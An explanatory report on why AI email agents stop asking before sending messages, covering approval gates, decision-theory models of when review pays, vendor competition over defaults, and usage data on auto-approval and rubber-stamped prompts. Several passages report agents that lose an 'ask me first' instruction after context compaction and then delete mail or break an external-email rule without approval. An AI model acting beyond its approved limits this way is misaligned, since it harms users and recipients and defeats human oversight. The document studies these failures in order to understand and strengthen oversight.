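# Why AI agents stop asking before they send messages: user demand, vendor competition and the reported damage

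## What send confirmation is and where it sits

Send confirmation is a step in which a person must approve a particular message before an AI agent can deliver it. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as an email account, to finish a task. Bhatia (2026) writes in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent can find the relevant information, write the email and send it. Without send confirmation between writing and sending, the result may be an unreviewed send, meaning a message that goes out in a user's name, or from a user's agent, without anyone reading it first.

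Three kinds of product do this work. An inbox-zero agent clears a mailbox by sorting, archiving and answering mail. An autonomous assistant completes a whole assignment once someone has set it up. This group includes sales agents that write to prospective customers. An always-on personal agent works in the background across a person's accounts and acts without a prompt each time. The kinds overlap in practice. For example, Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, manages an inbox with three always-on agents, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. Current products also include Salesforce's outbound sales agent Hunter, which *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026) lists among the company's September launches.

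The market for personal agents is young and crowded. 爱范儿's *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026) counts three launches in September 2026, two of them on consecutive days. By mid-October, Siegler's *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) described "a full-on war". There are three questions to answer about send confirmation: why users and vendors drop it, what harm follows, and whether competition between products removes it. Most of the quantitative evidence on these questions comes from coding agents, and most of the evidence of harm consists of individual stories.

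### One email, from arrival to delivery

Suppose a customer writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to the following week. The mail service notifies the agent's software, which passes the message to the model along with any instructions from the user and the vendor. The model works out what kind of message it is and whether it needs an answer. It then checks the calendar through a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its inputs and that ordinary software carries out. The calendar shows a free slot on Tuesday, and the model writes a reply proposing it.

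Up to this point nothing has left the user's account. The model then makes one more tool call, in effect "send this text to this address". What happens next depends on the software around the model, which developers call the harness.

If confirmation is on, the harness holds the call. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an approval request instead of executing the tool, and returns a saved state. The developer's application then approves or rejects the request, typically by asking a person, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. The state can be stored, so the answer may come much later. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has an equivalent component that also lets the person edit the action before it runs, or reject it with feedback.

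The pause for confirmation is the last point at which a person can reliably stop the message. Once the send call runs, a stop button may come too late. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the manual for an agent named Work, does not guarantee that the button will interrupt a running action, and tells users to "consider it as done" if the action has already reached the external system. AgentMail, a vendor of email software for agents, points out that someone who reads the log afterwards is providing oversight but cannot prevent the send.

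Approval can also come too early to count as send confirmation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent acts, which avoids a long series of prompts. This is useful supervision, but a plan for the customer's email might say only "reply and offer Tuesday", and the user would approve it without seeing the wording or the address line.

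### Four settings

The strictest arrangement is draft-only: the agent writes messages, but only the user can send them. The reply offering Tuesday stays in the drafts folder until the user opens it and presses Send. Lindy, a service for building agents, has a draft-only mode for Gmail.

When each message needs confirmation, the agent sends messages itself but must ask the user before each one. A box shows the user the reply meant for the customer, and the agent sends it once the user clicks to approve. The approval covers only that reply, so the next message brings up a new box.

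"Always allow" is a standing permission that lets the agent repeat a type of action without asking again. In Mistral's Work, the button sits beside the one that approves a single action, and it covers the function for the rest of the session. The permission therefore covers sending to any recipient, so a user who grants it for a note to a colleague also grants it for a note to a client. It makes more sense where actions of one type carry much the same risk. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets the agent read the calendar but still requires approval before it sends an invitation.

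Under auto-send, the agent sends messages without asking for approval each time. The customer receives the offer of Tuesday, and the user may find out from the Sent folder. Nylas, whose software connects applications to mailboxes, publishes a recipe for such an agent but recommends it only for narrow, low-stakes mail such as order confirmations and scheduling acknowledgements. It advises developers to run the agent in draft-only mode for at least 14 days first, and to keep human approval if the agent would have sent something wrong even once in that time.

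In the Nylas recipe, software checks then take the human's place. The program checks a kill switch, a list of permitted recipients and a cap on volume, in that order, and sends the message only if it passes all three. The recipe suggests starting with a cap of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day. An identifying key stops the same reply going out twice, and a log records every decision. These sensible precautions limit how many wrong messages can go out and to whom, but they don't check whether the reply is right.

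An always-allow permission on the send function has the same effect as auto-send while it lasts. Users normally choose auto-send when setting up the agent, whereas the always-allow button appears in the middle of a task, with a message waiting. Products can also mix the settings. AgentMail's sample agent sends routine replies by itself and holds those that involve financial authority, sensitive content or unknown contacts.

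Nylas' *AI-assisted vs. autonomous email workflows* classifies workflows by whether a human must approve an action before it executes. Draft-only mode and confirmation of each message require this approval, while always allow and auto-send do not. But a product that asks for confirmation can still send messages that nobody has reviewed, because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Nylas warns of drafts that people approve in bulk as a formality, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

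### An enforced gate and an instruction

There are two ways to make an agent ask before it sends, and when both work they look the same to the user. One is an enforced gate, a confirmation step built into the software that the model cannot skip. In OpenAI's toolkit, the developer marks a function as needing approval. The model can still call that function, but the call does not run until it is approved. Similarly, in AgentMail's design the model can report that a reply looks risky but cannot lift a hold.

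The other way is to tell the model to ask first. The model will usually comply, but nothing in the software forces it to, and the instruction can disappear.

The reason lies in how agents handle long jobs. A model works from its context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the user's instructions and everything the agent has read and done. When the window fills up, the harness compacts it by having a model write a short summary, which replaces the older text. The summary is meant to keep the task moving, so it tends to keep a goal such as "clear the inbox" but often leaves out a remark about how to go about it.

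*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an email agent still waits for approval after its context is compacted into a summary. The case of Summer Yue, a Meta alignment researcher, prompted the study. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduces, her agent lost an instruction to wait and began deleting her email. The study's agent, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, was told to suggest deletions and not act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

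In a broader test, Wang and colleagues planted many types of instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Firmer wording helped somewhat, as did placing the instruction near the end of the conversation. In one of their examples, a user wants Sarah to know about a delay, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". A summary can record that Sarah needs an email but omit the instruction to show drafts first, and the agent will still appear to be doing its job.

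In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through simulated sessions under rules that included never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke that rule while it was in view. After a single compaction, violations of it rose by 62 percentage points, and violations of a rule to write emails only in English rose by 67 points. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not rise when the rules were in the system message, a standing text that the harness preserved, but rose by 50 points when the same rules were given as a user's instruction. An instruction such as "ask me first" is therefore less protected when a user types it into the chat than when it is in the system message. However, Chen set the compaction summaries to be very short, and two of the seven models hardly broke the rules at all across the full set of tasks.

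Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that compaction in real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do around six times more often than specifications of what to build. They argue that an agent can recover much of its task by rereading its own files, but a rule the user typed once may exist nowhere else.

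The mailbox test measured deletions, Chen's rules were outright prohibitions rather than requests to ask, and the third study looked at programming. It is therefore an inference that an agent will send mail without asking once it loses an "ask me first" instruction, but a reasonable one, since that instruction has the same form and is kept in the same place as the instructions in those studies. A simple fix is to keep the user's rules in a separate list and add them back after compaction, which preserved more than 90% of them when Wang and colleagues tried it. The model still has to obey the restored rules, whereas a gate works even if the model ignores them.

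People can bypass a gate. The user may approve messages without reading them or click "always allow", and the vendor may ship the product with the gate off. Unlike an instruction, which can disappear without anyone choosing to remove it, a gate is usually lost because of somebody's decision, and convenience and competition influence those decisions.

### Why sending differs from reading or sorting

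Reading and sorting happen inside the user's own account. If an agent files an invoice under newsletters, the user can move it back without anyone else knowing. Mistral's manual makes a roughly similar distinction. It describes functions that only retrieve information as usually safe to authorise in advance, and recommends manual approval, at least at first, for those that create, update, delete, send or post. A mistaken deletion harms the user first, but a sent message involves someone else. A customer who is wrongly offered an appointment on Tuesday may cancel another one to accept it, and the user can correct the mistake only by sending a second message.

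The message also carries the user's name. Siegler is happy to let agents decide which emails deserve attention, but he rejects every reply they draft, partly because he wants to know what they are "actually saying to people in my name". Some agents have their own address instead. Manus does this with Cue, an agent that 爱范儿 describes as having its own mailbox, phone number and wallet. Nylas recommends separate accounts for agents that take part in a correspondence in their own right, so that the agent's mistakes don't go out under a user's name, although the recipient still receives them.

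Recalling a message after sending it rarely helps. Gmail's Undo Send gives the sender 5 seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). After that, the sender can't get the message back, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Microsoft offers no recall for personal Outlook.com accounts, only an optional delay of 5 or 10 seconds before the message goes.

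Work and school accounts on Microsoft 365 do have a true recall function. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, written for administrators, explains that the newer version can delete even messages that people have already read, unless the organisation turns that option off. This corrects Microsoft's general help page, which limits recall to unopened messages. Recall works only inside one organisation, so it cannot reach a customer at another company. It also cannot reach a copy that a colleague has forwarded by hand, and deleting a message does not make the reader forget it. The undo windows suit a person who has just pressed Send and notices a mistake in the next few seconds, but under auto-send there may be nobody at the screen.

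## Theory: when asking is worth the trouble, and what competition does to it

Users can't reliably recall a sent message, so mistakes need to be caught before it goes out. But checking takes the user's time, and most drafts need no correction. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the risk of a mistake against the time spent checking, and a 1999 rule written for an email assistant still fits the problem well.

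### Horvitz's rule

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that scheduled meetings from email. When the user opened a message in Outlook, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 example messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the result, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

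The choice between acting and doing nothing involves four outcomes, since the agent may act or not and the user may want the action or not. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and picks the option with the higher average. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and D the damage from acting when the user does not, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)D, and the two are equal at

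p* = D / (B + D)

The agent should act when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above the threshold p*, and hold back when p is below it. If an unwanted action does three times as much damage as a wanted one does good, p* is 75%.

Asking is a third option. A question is always a small nuisance, but it prevents the unwanted action. The agent should do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle range and act when p is high. For example, with made-up values of 10 for B, 30 for D and 1 for the nuisance of a question, the agent should ask when p is between 10% and about 97%. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 99.9%.

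These thresholds change with the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is absorbed in other work, which is a reason to hold back, while failing to act is worse when the user is in a hurry.

LookOut had an easier job than today's agents. It typically erred by opening a calendar that nobody needed, and the user still checked the appointment before saving it. Even its most autonomous setting was closer to draft-only than to auto-send. An agent that sends mail can do far more damage, so it should ask in a much wider range of cases.

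*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to language models. Its agent asked a question when the expected gain from an answer exceeded the user's effort in giving one. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. However, the agent asked questions to clarify vague requests, not to confirm a finished message before sending it.

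*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a broader framework, adds that a question has no informational value if the answer does not change the agent's beliefs, its authority to act or the value of its next actions. An approval from a user who has not read the message comes close to this, because it authorises the message but provides no evidence that the message is right.

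### When a finished draft is worth checking

Suppose the agent has written a reply and can either send it or show it to the user first. Let p be the probability that the user would want the message sent as written, L the loss from sending a bad message, and c the burden of one review. The share of bad messages that the user catches in review is q. Horvitz has no separate term for q, but it matters a great deal for a task that people do 40 times a day.

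If the agent sends without asking, the average loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still suffers from the bad drafts that slip through, for an average loss of c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L. Asking is better when that sum is smaller than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

q(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents, and the right side is the burden of the review. The formula leaves out the chance that a user rejects a good draft and, unless c includes it, any harm from a reply that waits hours for approval.

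Suppose an agent writes 40 drafts a day, the user spends 20 seconds reviewing each, one draft in 200 is bad, and review catches 70% of the bad ones. Review then takes a little over 13 minutes a day, and the user reads about 286 drafts, or about 95 minutes' worth, for each bad send prevented. If the agent improves until only one draft in 2,000 is bad, preventing one bad send takes about 16 hours of review.

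The table shows how large the loss from a bad send must be for review to be worth the user's time, valued at $30 an hour. In the last row, the user has also become half as good at spotting errors.

| Bad drafts | Share caught | Review time per bad send prevented | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 70% | 95 minutes | $48 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 70% | 16 hours | $476 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 35% | 32 hours | $952 |

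On these figures, a user whose agent can do nothing worse than muddle a lunch invitation should turn confirmation off, and probably should have done so even before the agent improved.

A rare, very costly message changes the answer. With the better agent and the same 70% catch rate, suppose 99 in 100 bad sends cost $50 each and the other costs $100,000, perhaps because a confidential bid goes to a competitor. The average loss is then about $1,050, more than twice the break-even figure, so the user should review every draft. But at 40 drafts a day, a $100,000 loss would come up only about once in 5,000 days, so nearly every user would go years without one and could easily conclude that checking was pointless.

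Checking selectively would be better still. If software could pick out the two drafts a day that might contain a disaster, the user could prevent just as many disasters with 40 seconds of reading. The other 38 drafts aren't worth reading, because each review would cost about 17 cents and prevent less than 2 cents of loss. AgentMail's sample agent, which holds only the riskier replies, works roughly this way. The weakness is that the filter can miss a disastrous draft that looks like routine mail, which then goes out unread.

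### Reviewers who stop looking

The drop from 70% to 35% is invented, but there is good reason to expect q to fall as agents improve. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in simulated baggage screening, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, and that trained radiologists and security officers are also affected. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

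All of this evidence comes from visual search, and looking for a knife in an X-ray image differs from noticing a wrong date in an email. The effect may also be weaker when people approve emails. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which it appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and a person who approves an email rarely finds that out straight away.

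Incentives have the same effect. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people who work with a more accurate AI have less reason to make an effort themselves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises a related result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, until an employer may rationally prefer to accept occasional failures. Users of personal agents review their mail unpaid, so nobody is trying to keep them vigilant.

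Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes beyond attention. They draw on a 1983 observation known as the irony of automation, that operators lose skill and awareness as machines take over and so are least prepared when they need to step in. For email, this would mean that a user who no longer writes to a client forgets what the client was promised and can't see that a draft contradicts it.

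A tired user also spends less time on each draft, so c falls along with q. If both fall by half, the case for confirmation is unchanged. But a user who clicks "approve" in one second without reading catches nothing, so even that second is wasted, however large L is. A better display may not help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

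A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer bad messages. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. Bad messages could increase in the same way if an agent makes writing effortless and people send many more messages.

### Two vendors

Now suppose two vendors sell equally good agents at the same price, and each must decide whether its agent asks before every send or sends automatically. Assume that asking saves users more trouble than it causes them. Careful buyers work this out and choose an agent that asks. Other buyers judge by the first day, when an agent that asks shows them 40 approval boxes and probably no bad drafts.

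This reasonably describes what a new user sees. In the worked example, the first bad draft comes after about five days on average, or after 50 days with the better agent. Even then the user may never hear of it, because a customer who receives a strange reply may not write back. *Competition for Attention* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2015) models markets in which buyers attend to whatever stands out most, and an approval box stands out more than an error that hasn't happened yet.

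Suppose 30 buyers in 100 are careful. If both vendors' agents ask for confirmation, each vendor gets 50 customers. If one vendor drops confirmation, it wins the other 70 buyers and leaves its rival with 30. The rival can get back to 50 by dropping confirmation too. Both vendors then have the same sales as before, but neither agent asks. A vendor that restored confirmation on its own would fall back to 30.

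Both vendors drop the confirmation step if careful buyers are fewer than half of all buyers, and by the same reasoning both keep it if they are more than half. The result changes if bad sends cost the vendor something. Let m be the profit on a customer and k the part of it that a vendor with auto-send expects to lose to claims, refunds and bad publicity. Dropping confirmation is then stable for both vendors only while the share of careful buyers is below (1 − k/m)/2. If k is a fifth of m, the limit is 40%, and if k is half of m, it is 25%.

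A vendor can offer confirmation as an optional setting. Careful buyers switch it on, the vendor also keeps the buyers who don't want it, and vendors then compete over the default. If most people keep the setting they find, the default determines how much mail goes out unreviewed. LookOut had a similar arrangement, with default utilities that users could change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes the vendor's dilemma: a permissive default is convenient but prone to incidents, while a restrictive one is safe but gets in the user's way. The paper adds that "always allow" clicks only widen an agent's permissions, and that there is no systematic way to narrow them again. Even a product that starts out restrictive therefore tends to become more permissive with use.

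*Inattentive Consumers and Product Quality* (Armstrong and Chen, 2007) models a market in which every buyer sees the price but only attentive buyers see the quality. The rest buy the cheapest product and assume it is good, so a firm can profit by "cheating", or selling a worthless product at a low price. For agents, the annoyance of approval boxes corresponds to price, and bad sends correspond to poor quality. In the paper's example with two firms and half the buyers attentive, each firm cheats with a probability of about 59%. If 90% of buyers are attentive, the paper's formula gives about 11%.

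Armstrong and Chen find that when many sellers compete, about half of them cheat, whatever the share of attentive buyers. When most buyers are attentive, adding sellers therefore makes cheating more common. In the 90% case, the paper's formula gives a cheating rate of about 37% with five sellers. Competition reduces the profit from attentive buyers, so cheating inattentive ones becomes relatively more attractive. The comparison with agents exaggerates the danger in one respect, since an agent that sends without confirmation is still useful and handles most mail well.

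A careful vendor may win no business by advertising its rival's weakness. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, using a hotel whose rooms cost $100 to supply. The hotel advertises them at $80 and earns the other $20 from extras such as parking and telephone calls. An honest rival charges $100, includes the extras and warns the public about the hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning does best to book the $80 room and avoid the extras, at a cost of perhaps $10 in inconvenience. The rival therefore gains nothing from educating the guest, which they call the "curse of debiasing". In their model, firms can go on hiding a charge if the share of unaware buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the charge divided by its price, which is one half in the hotel example ($10 divided by $20).

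A vendor that warns people about unreviewed mail could likewise fail to win them as customers, because someone who takes the warning seriously can keep the rival's smoother agent and switch on confirmation for important clients. The parallel is loose, because the hotel uses its hidden charges to lower the room price, while an agent vendor earns nothing when its agent sends a bad message. Still, it suggests that the easier a setting is to change, the less a rival gains by warning customers about it.

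### Costs that fall on recipients

Even careful buyers would count only their own losses. Suppose one draft in 200 is bad, and sending it costs the user $20 in embarrassment and repair and the recipient $60 in wasted time. If review catches 70% of bad drafts, each review saves the user about 7 cents and costs them about 17, so it makes sense for the user to switch it off. With the recipient's losses included, each review saves 28 cents, more than it costs. The recipient would be willing to pay for the check but has no say in the decision, and the vendor has no reason to bring it up.

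Economists call this an externality, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it wherever firms use agents whose work nobody verifies. In their model, a firm spends more on verification when it runs more agents or faces more liability, and less when its agents are better aligned. When nobody has to pay for failures, verification falls to the minimum. Applied to mail, their model implies that the user or the vendor has to bear the cost of failures in some form, and that better information for buyers won't be enough.

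Checking every message isn't worthwhile for everyone. If only one draft in 2,000 is bad, the same $80 of combined losses makes each review worth less than 3 cents, and compulsory confirmation would waste time. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a different reason for caution. In its model, agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work, and owners can pay for verification to limit this. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. More spending on verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off, although a small shift of money from AI capacity to verification can. The wage effect has no obvious counterpart in checking messages, but the warning against assuming that more checking is always better still applies.

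### How confirmation could become a selling point

The two-vendor model depends on careful buyers being a minority, and public incidents could change that. A disaster that happens to one user once in 5,000 days happens about 20 times a day across a vendor's 100,000 users. Few buyers will experience one, but many will learn from news coverage about a risk that didn't show up on their first day with the agent. If the share of careful buyers rises from 30% to 60%, the competition that led vendors to remove confirmation leads them to restore it.

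Gabaix and Laibson also show that hiding information fails when buyers are fully rational, because they take silence as bad news and every firm then prefers to disclose. Few individuals shop like this, but a large company's purchasing department comes closer. It can demand to know what an agent will send without asking, and it is responsible for the consequences. The people who choose the product also won't have to click through the approvals themselves, so first-day annoyance should matter less to them.

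Liability changes the vendor's incentives directly. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a competitive advantage once producing text and code costs almost nothing, and they expect firms to earn their money by guaranteeing results. A vendor that covered losses from bad sends would want confirmation, at least on risky messages, because preventing mistakes would reduce what it had to pay.

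Some users also prefer to be asked. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended Horvitz's single decision to tasks with many steps. In its study, 48 people supervised error-prone agents, and 39 of them preferred an agent that asked at well-chosen points to one that asked only at the end. Participants also finished 13.5% sooner with the first agent, because they caught errors before it built on them. Both agents asked for some checking, so the study doesn't show that people prefer confirmation to none, and one participant in the team's earlier interviews said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The time saving also depends on long tasks and frequent errors, so a good agent writing a short reply would save little time by asking.

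Selective confirmation may be the best hope for keeping the valuable checks. An agent that asks twice a day instead of 40 times is hardly more annoying than one that never asks, so a vendor could keep those checks without losing buyers who judge an agent by its first day of use. Competition had not eliminated approval steps by April 2026, when Wang, Li and Tian found them in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed. But that count includes many coding agents, and users may have switched approval off in products that offer it.

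Which side is right depends mainly on what share of buyers consider more than the first day of use and what share of the damage vendors bear. Theory can't supply either number, but both are probably low for personal agents at present. Business buyers have more reason to look ahead and more power to make vendors pay for damage, so products sold to companies should keep confirmation steps longer.

### Three predictions

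If this reasoning is right, users will turn confirmation off as they gain experience. Each harmless draft raises their estimate of p, and boredom lowers q, so reviewing seems less worthwhile. The prediction would be wrong if people approved messages one by one as often in their sixth month as in their first. A fair test would follow the same people over time, because users who hate approval boxes may quit early, leaving a more patient group. Users who respond to the stakes should also keep confirmation on for clients and payments long after they drop it for routine mail.

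New entrants' agents can be expected to ask before sending less often than incumbents' agents, because a newcomer has to win customers on first impressions and has less reputation and money to lose when a message goes wrong. A test of this should compare default settings in products of the same kind at the same date, since otherwise a general drift towards auto-send could look like a difference between old and new firms. Newcomers that sell to banks or law firms may well be exceptions.

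Public incidents should lead vendors to restore confirmation, starting with the vendor involved and then, if buyers in general have become more careful, its rivals. A change in defaults soon after an incident would support this prediction. If the vendor instead improved its filter or capped volume but left auto-send on, that would count against the prediction, even if its mail became safer. The change may not last. Gabaix and Laibson point out that buyers forget and that new, unaware ones keep arriving, so a vendor that restores confirmation after a scandal should come under pressure to drop it again once public attention fades.

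## Usage data: how often people stop approving

The best test so far of whether users turn confirmation off as they gain experience comes from programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API records cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which tool calls belong to the same job, so it analysed each call separately. To protect privacy, it had Claude classify the records instead of letting researchers read them.

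### Auto-approval and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, the coding equivalent of auto-send. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been changing a default that didn't suit them.

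The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, so part of the rise could reflect which users stayed rather than users changing their habits.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that beginners supervise by approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, arguing that what matters is whether a person can intervene.

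This account is plausible for coding, but the interruption rate is a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also plots interruptions and auto-approval separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve.

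*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy compensated for it elsewhere. More autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action tested, and had no significant link with the use of other safeguards. Still, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which fits Anthropic's account.

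The main problem with relying on interruptions for email is timing. Programmers can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it, as Anthropic points out, so a late interruption can still prevent most of the damage. But an agent might answer a customer in seconds, before anyone could interrupt it, and a sent email usually can't be recalled. Interruptions are more useful for bulk mail, where a salesperson who notices the wrong name in the third of 200 emails can still stop the other 197.

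### A million tool calls

Anthropic also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

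That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. It understates the share of jobs that end in an irreversible action, because long jobs contribute more calls. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all jobs are coding tasks of 200 calls each, and the other half are email tasks of four calls each, one of which sends a message. Sends would make up only 0.5% of calls, even though half of all jobs ended in one. In the actual sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

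The 73% also doesn't measure the share of emails that someone checked. The irreversible calls are so few that all or none of them could fall among the 27% with no apparent human involvement. For email, the useful figure would be the share of irreversible calls that a person approved, and neither percentage gives it.

Claude's classifications add further uncertainty. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. One difficulty is that a conversation may contain text from people who aren't directing the agent, such as a customer asking to move a meeting, and a mail agent handles such text all day. Even when a user was involved, they may only have typed "clear my inbox" an hour earlier.

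The data could also overstate how often agents send messages without approval. A company might have staff review outgoing mail in a separate program that Anthropic can't see. Some calls may come from simulations, where no customer receives anything.

Two of the groups of calls that Anthropic lists as most autonomous involve messages. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean the agent works more independently, sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and monitoring email for urgent business messages scored 7.5. Claude rated both low-risk, at 1.7 out of 10. Some businesses therefore seem to let agents send routine notices with little direction, although the scores don't show whether anyone approved the text.

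### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no breakdown by type of action. Anthropic later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, compares repeated approval to the way people get used to security warnings.

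You can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether users review requests carefully. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad, a careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has the same 97% acceptance rate as a careless user who rejects 30 at random. The careless user stops about one bad request and lets about 29 through.

To tell careful approval from approval without reading, researchers need to know which requests people reject. They could plant bad requests and count how many of those people catch, or have an independent reviewer grade a sample of approved requests. Timing each decision would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

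Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands planted early in a session but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

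The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default. Even so, such a low catch rate makes it hard to believe that most people approve requests because they have read them and found them harmless.

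It also changes the earlier calculation of when a draft is worth checking. With one bad draft in 200 and 20 seconds per review, confirmation was worthwhile if a bad send cost at least $48, assuming that users caught 70% of bad drafts. If they catch only 13.6%, the break-even loss rises to about $245, and at 5% it is about $667. But people who catch so few probably aren't spending 20 seconds on each draft. If they spend two seconds and still catch 13.6%, the break-even loss is only about $25, so quick review can be worthwhile even when it misses most bad drafts.

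Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A draft email is like a plan in that it is ordinary prose and the user is likely to have opinions about it. Siegler, for example, rejects every reply that agents draft. People may therefore accept far fewer than 93% of drafts, at least until the agent learns how they write. But a user who has already reviewed dozens of scheduling replies that day may give the next one no more attention than a shell command.

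Acceptance rates also leave out actions that triggered no prompt. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. The 97% therefore covers only requests that users had not approved in advance. Automated reviewers are reducing the number of prompts further. At the coding company Cursor, only about 7% of chats under such a reviewer interrupt the user even once, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

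### Which requests people wave through

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, at 36%, and the least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. The internet and tools category is the closest to messaging, since an email account is a connected tool, but it also covers harmless web searches.

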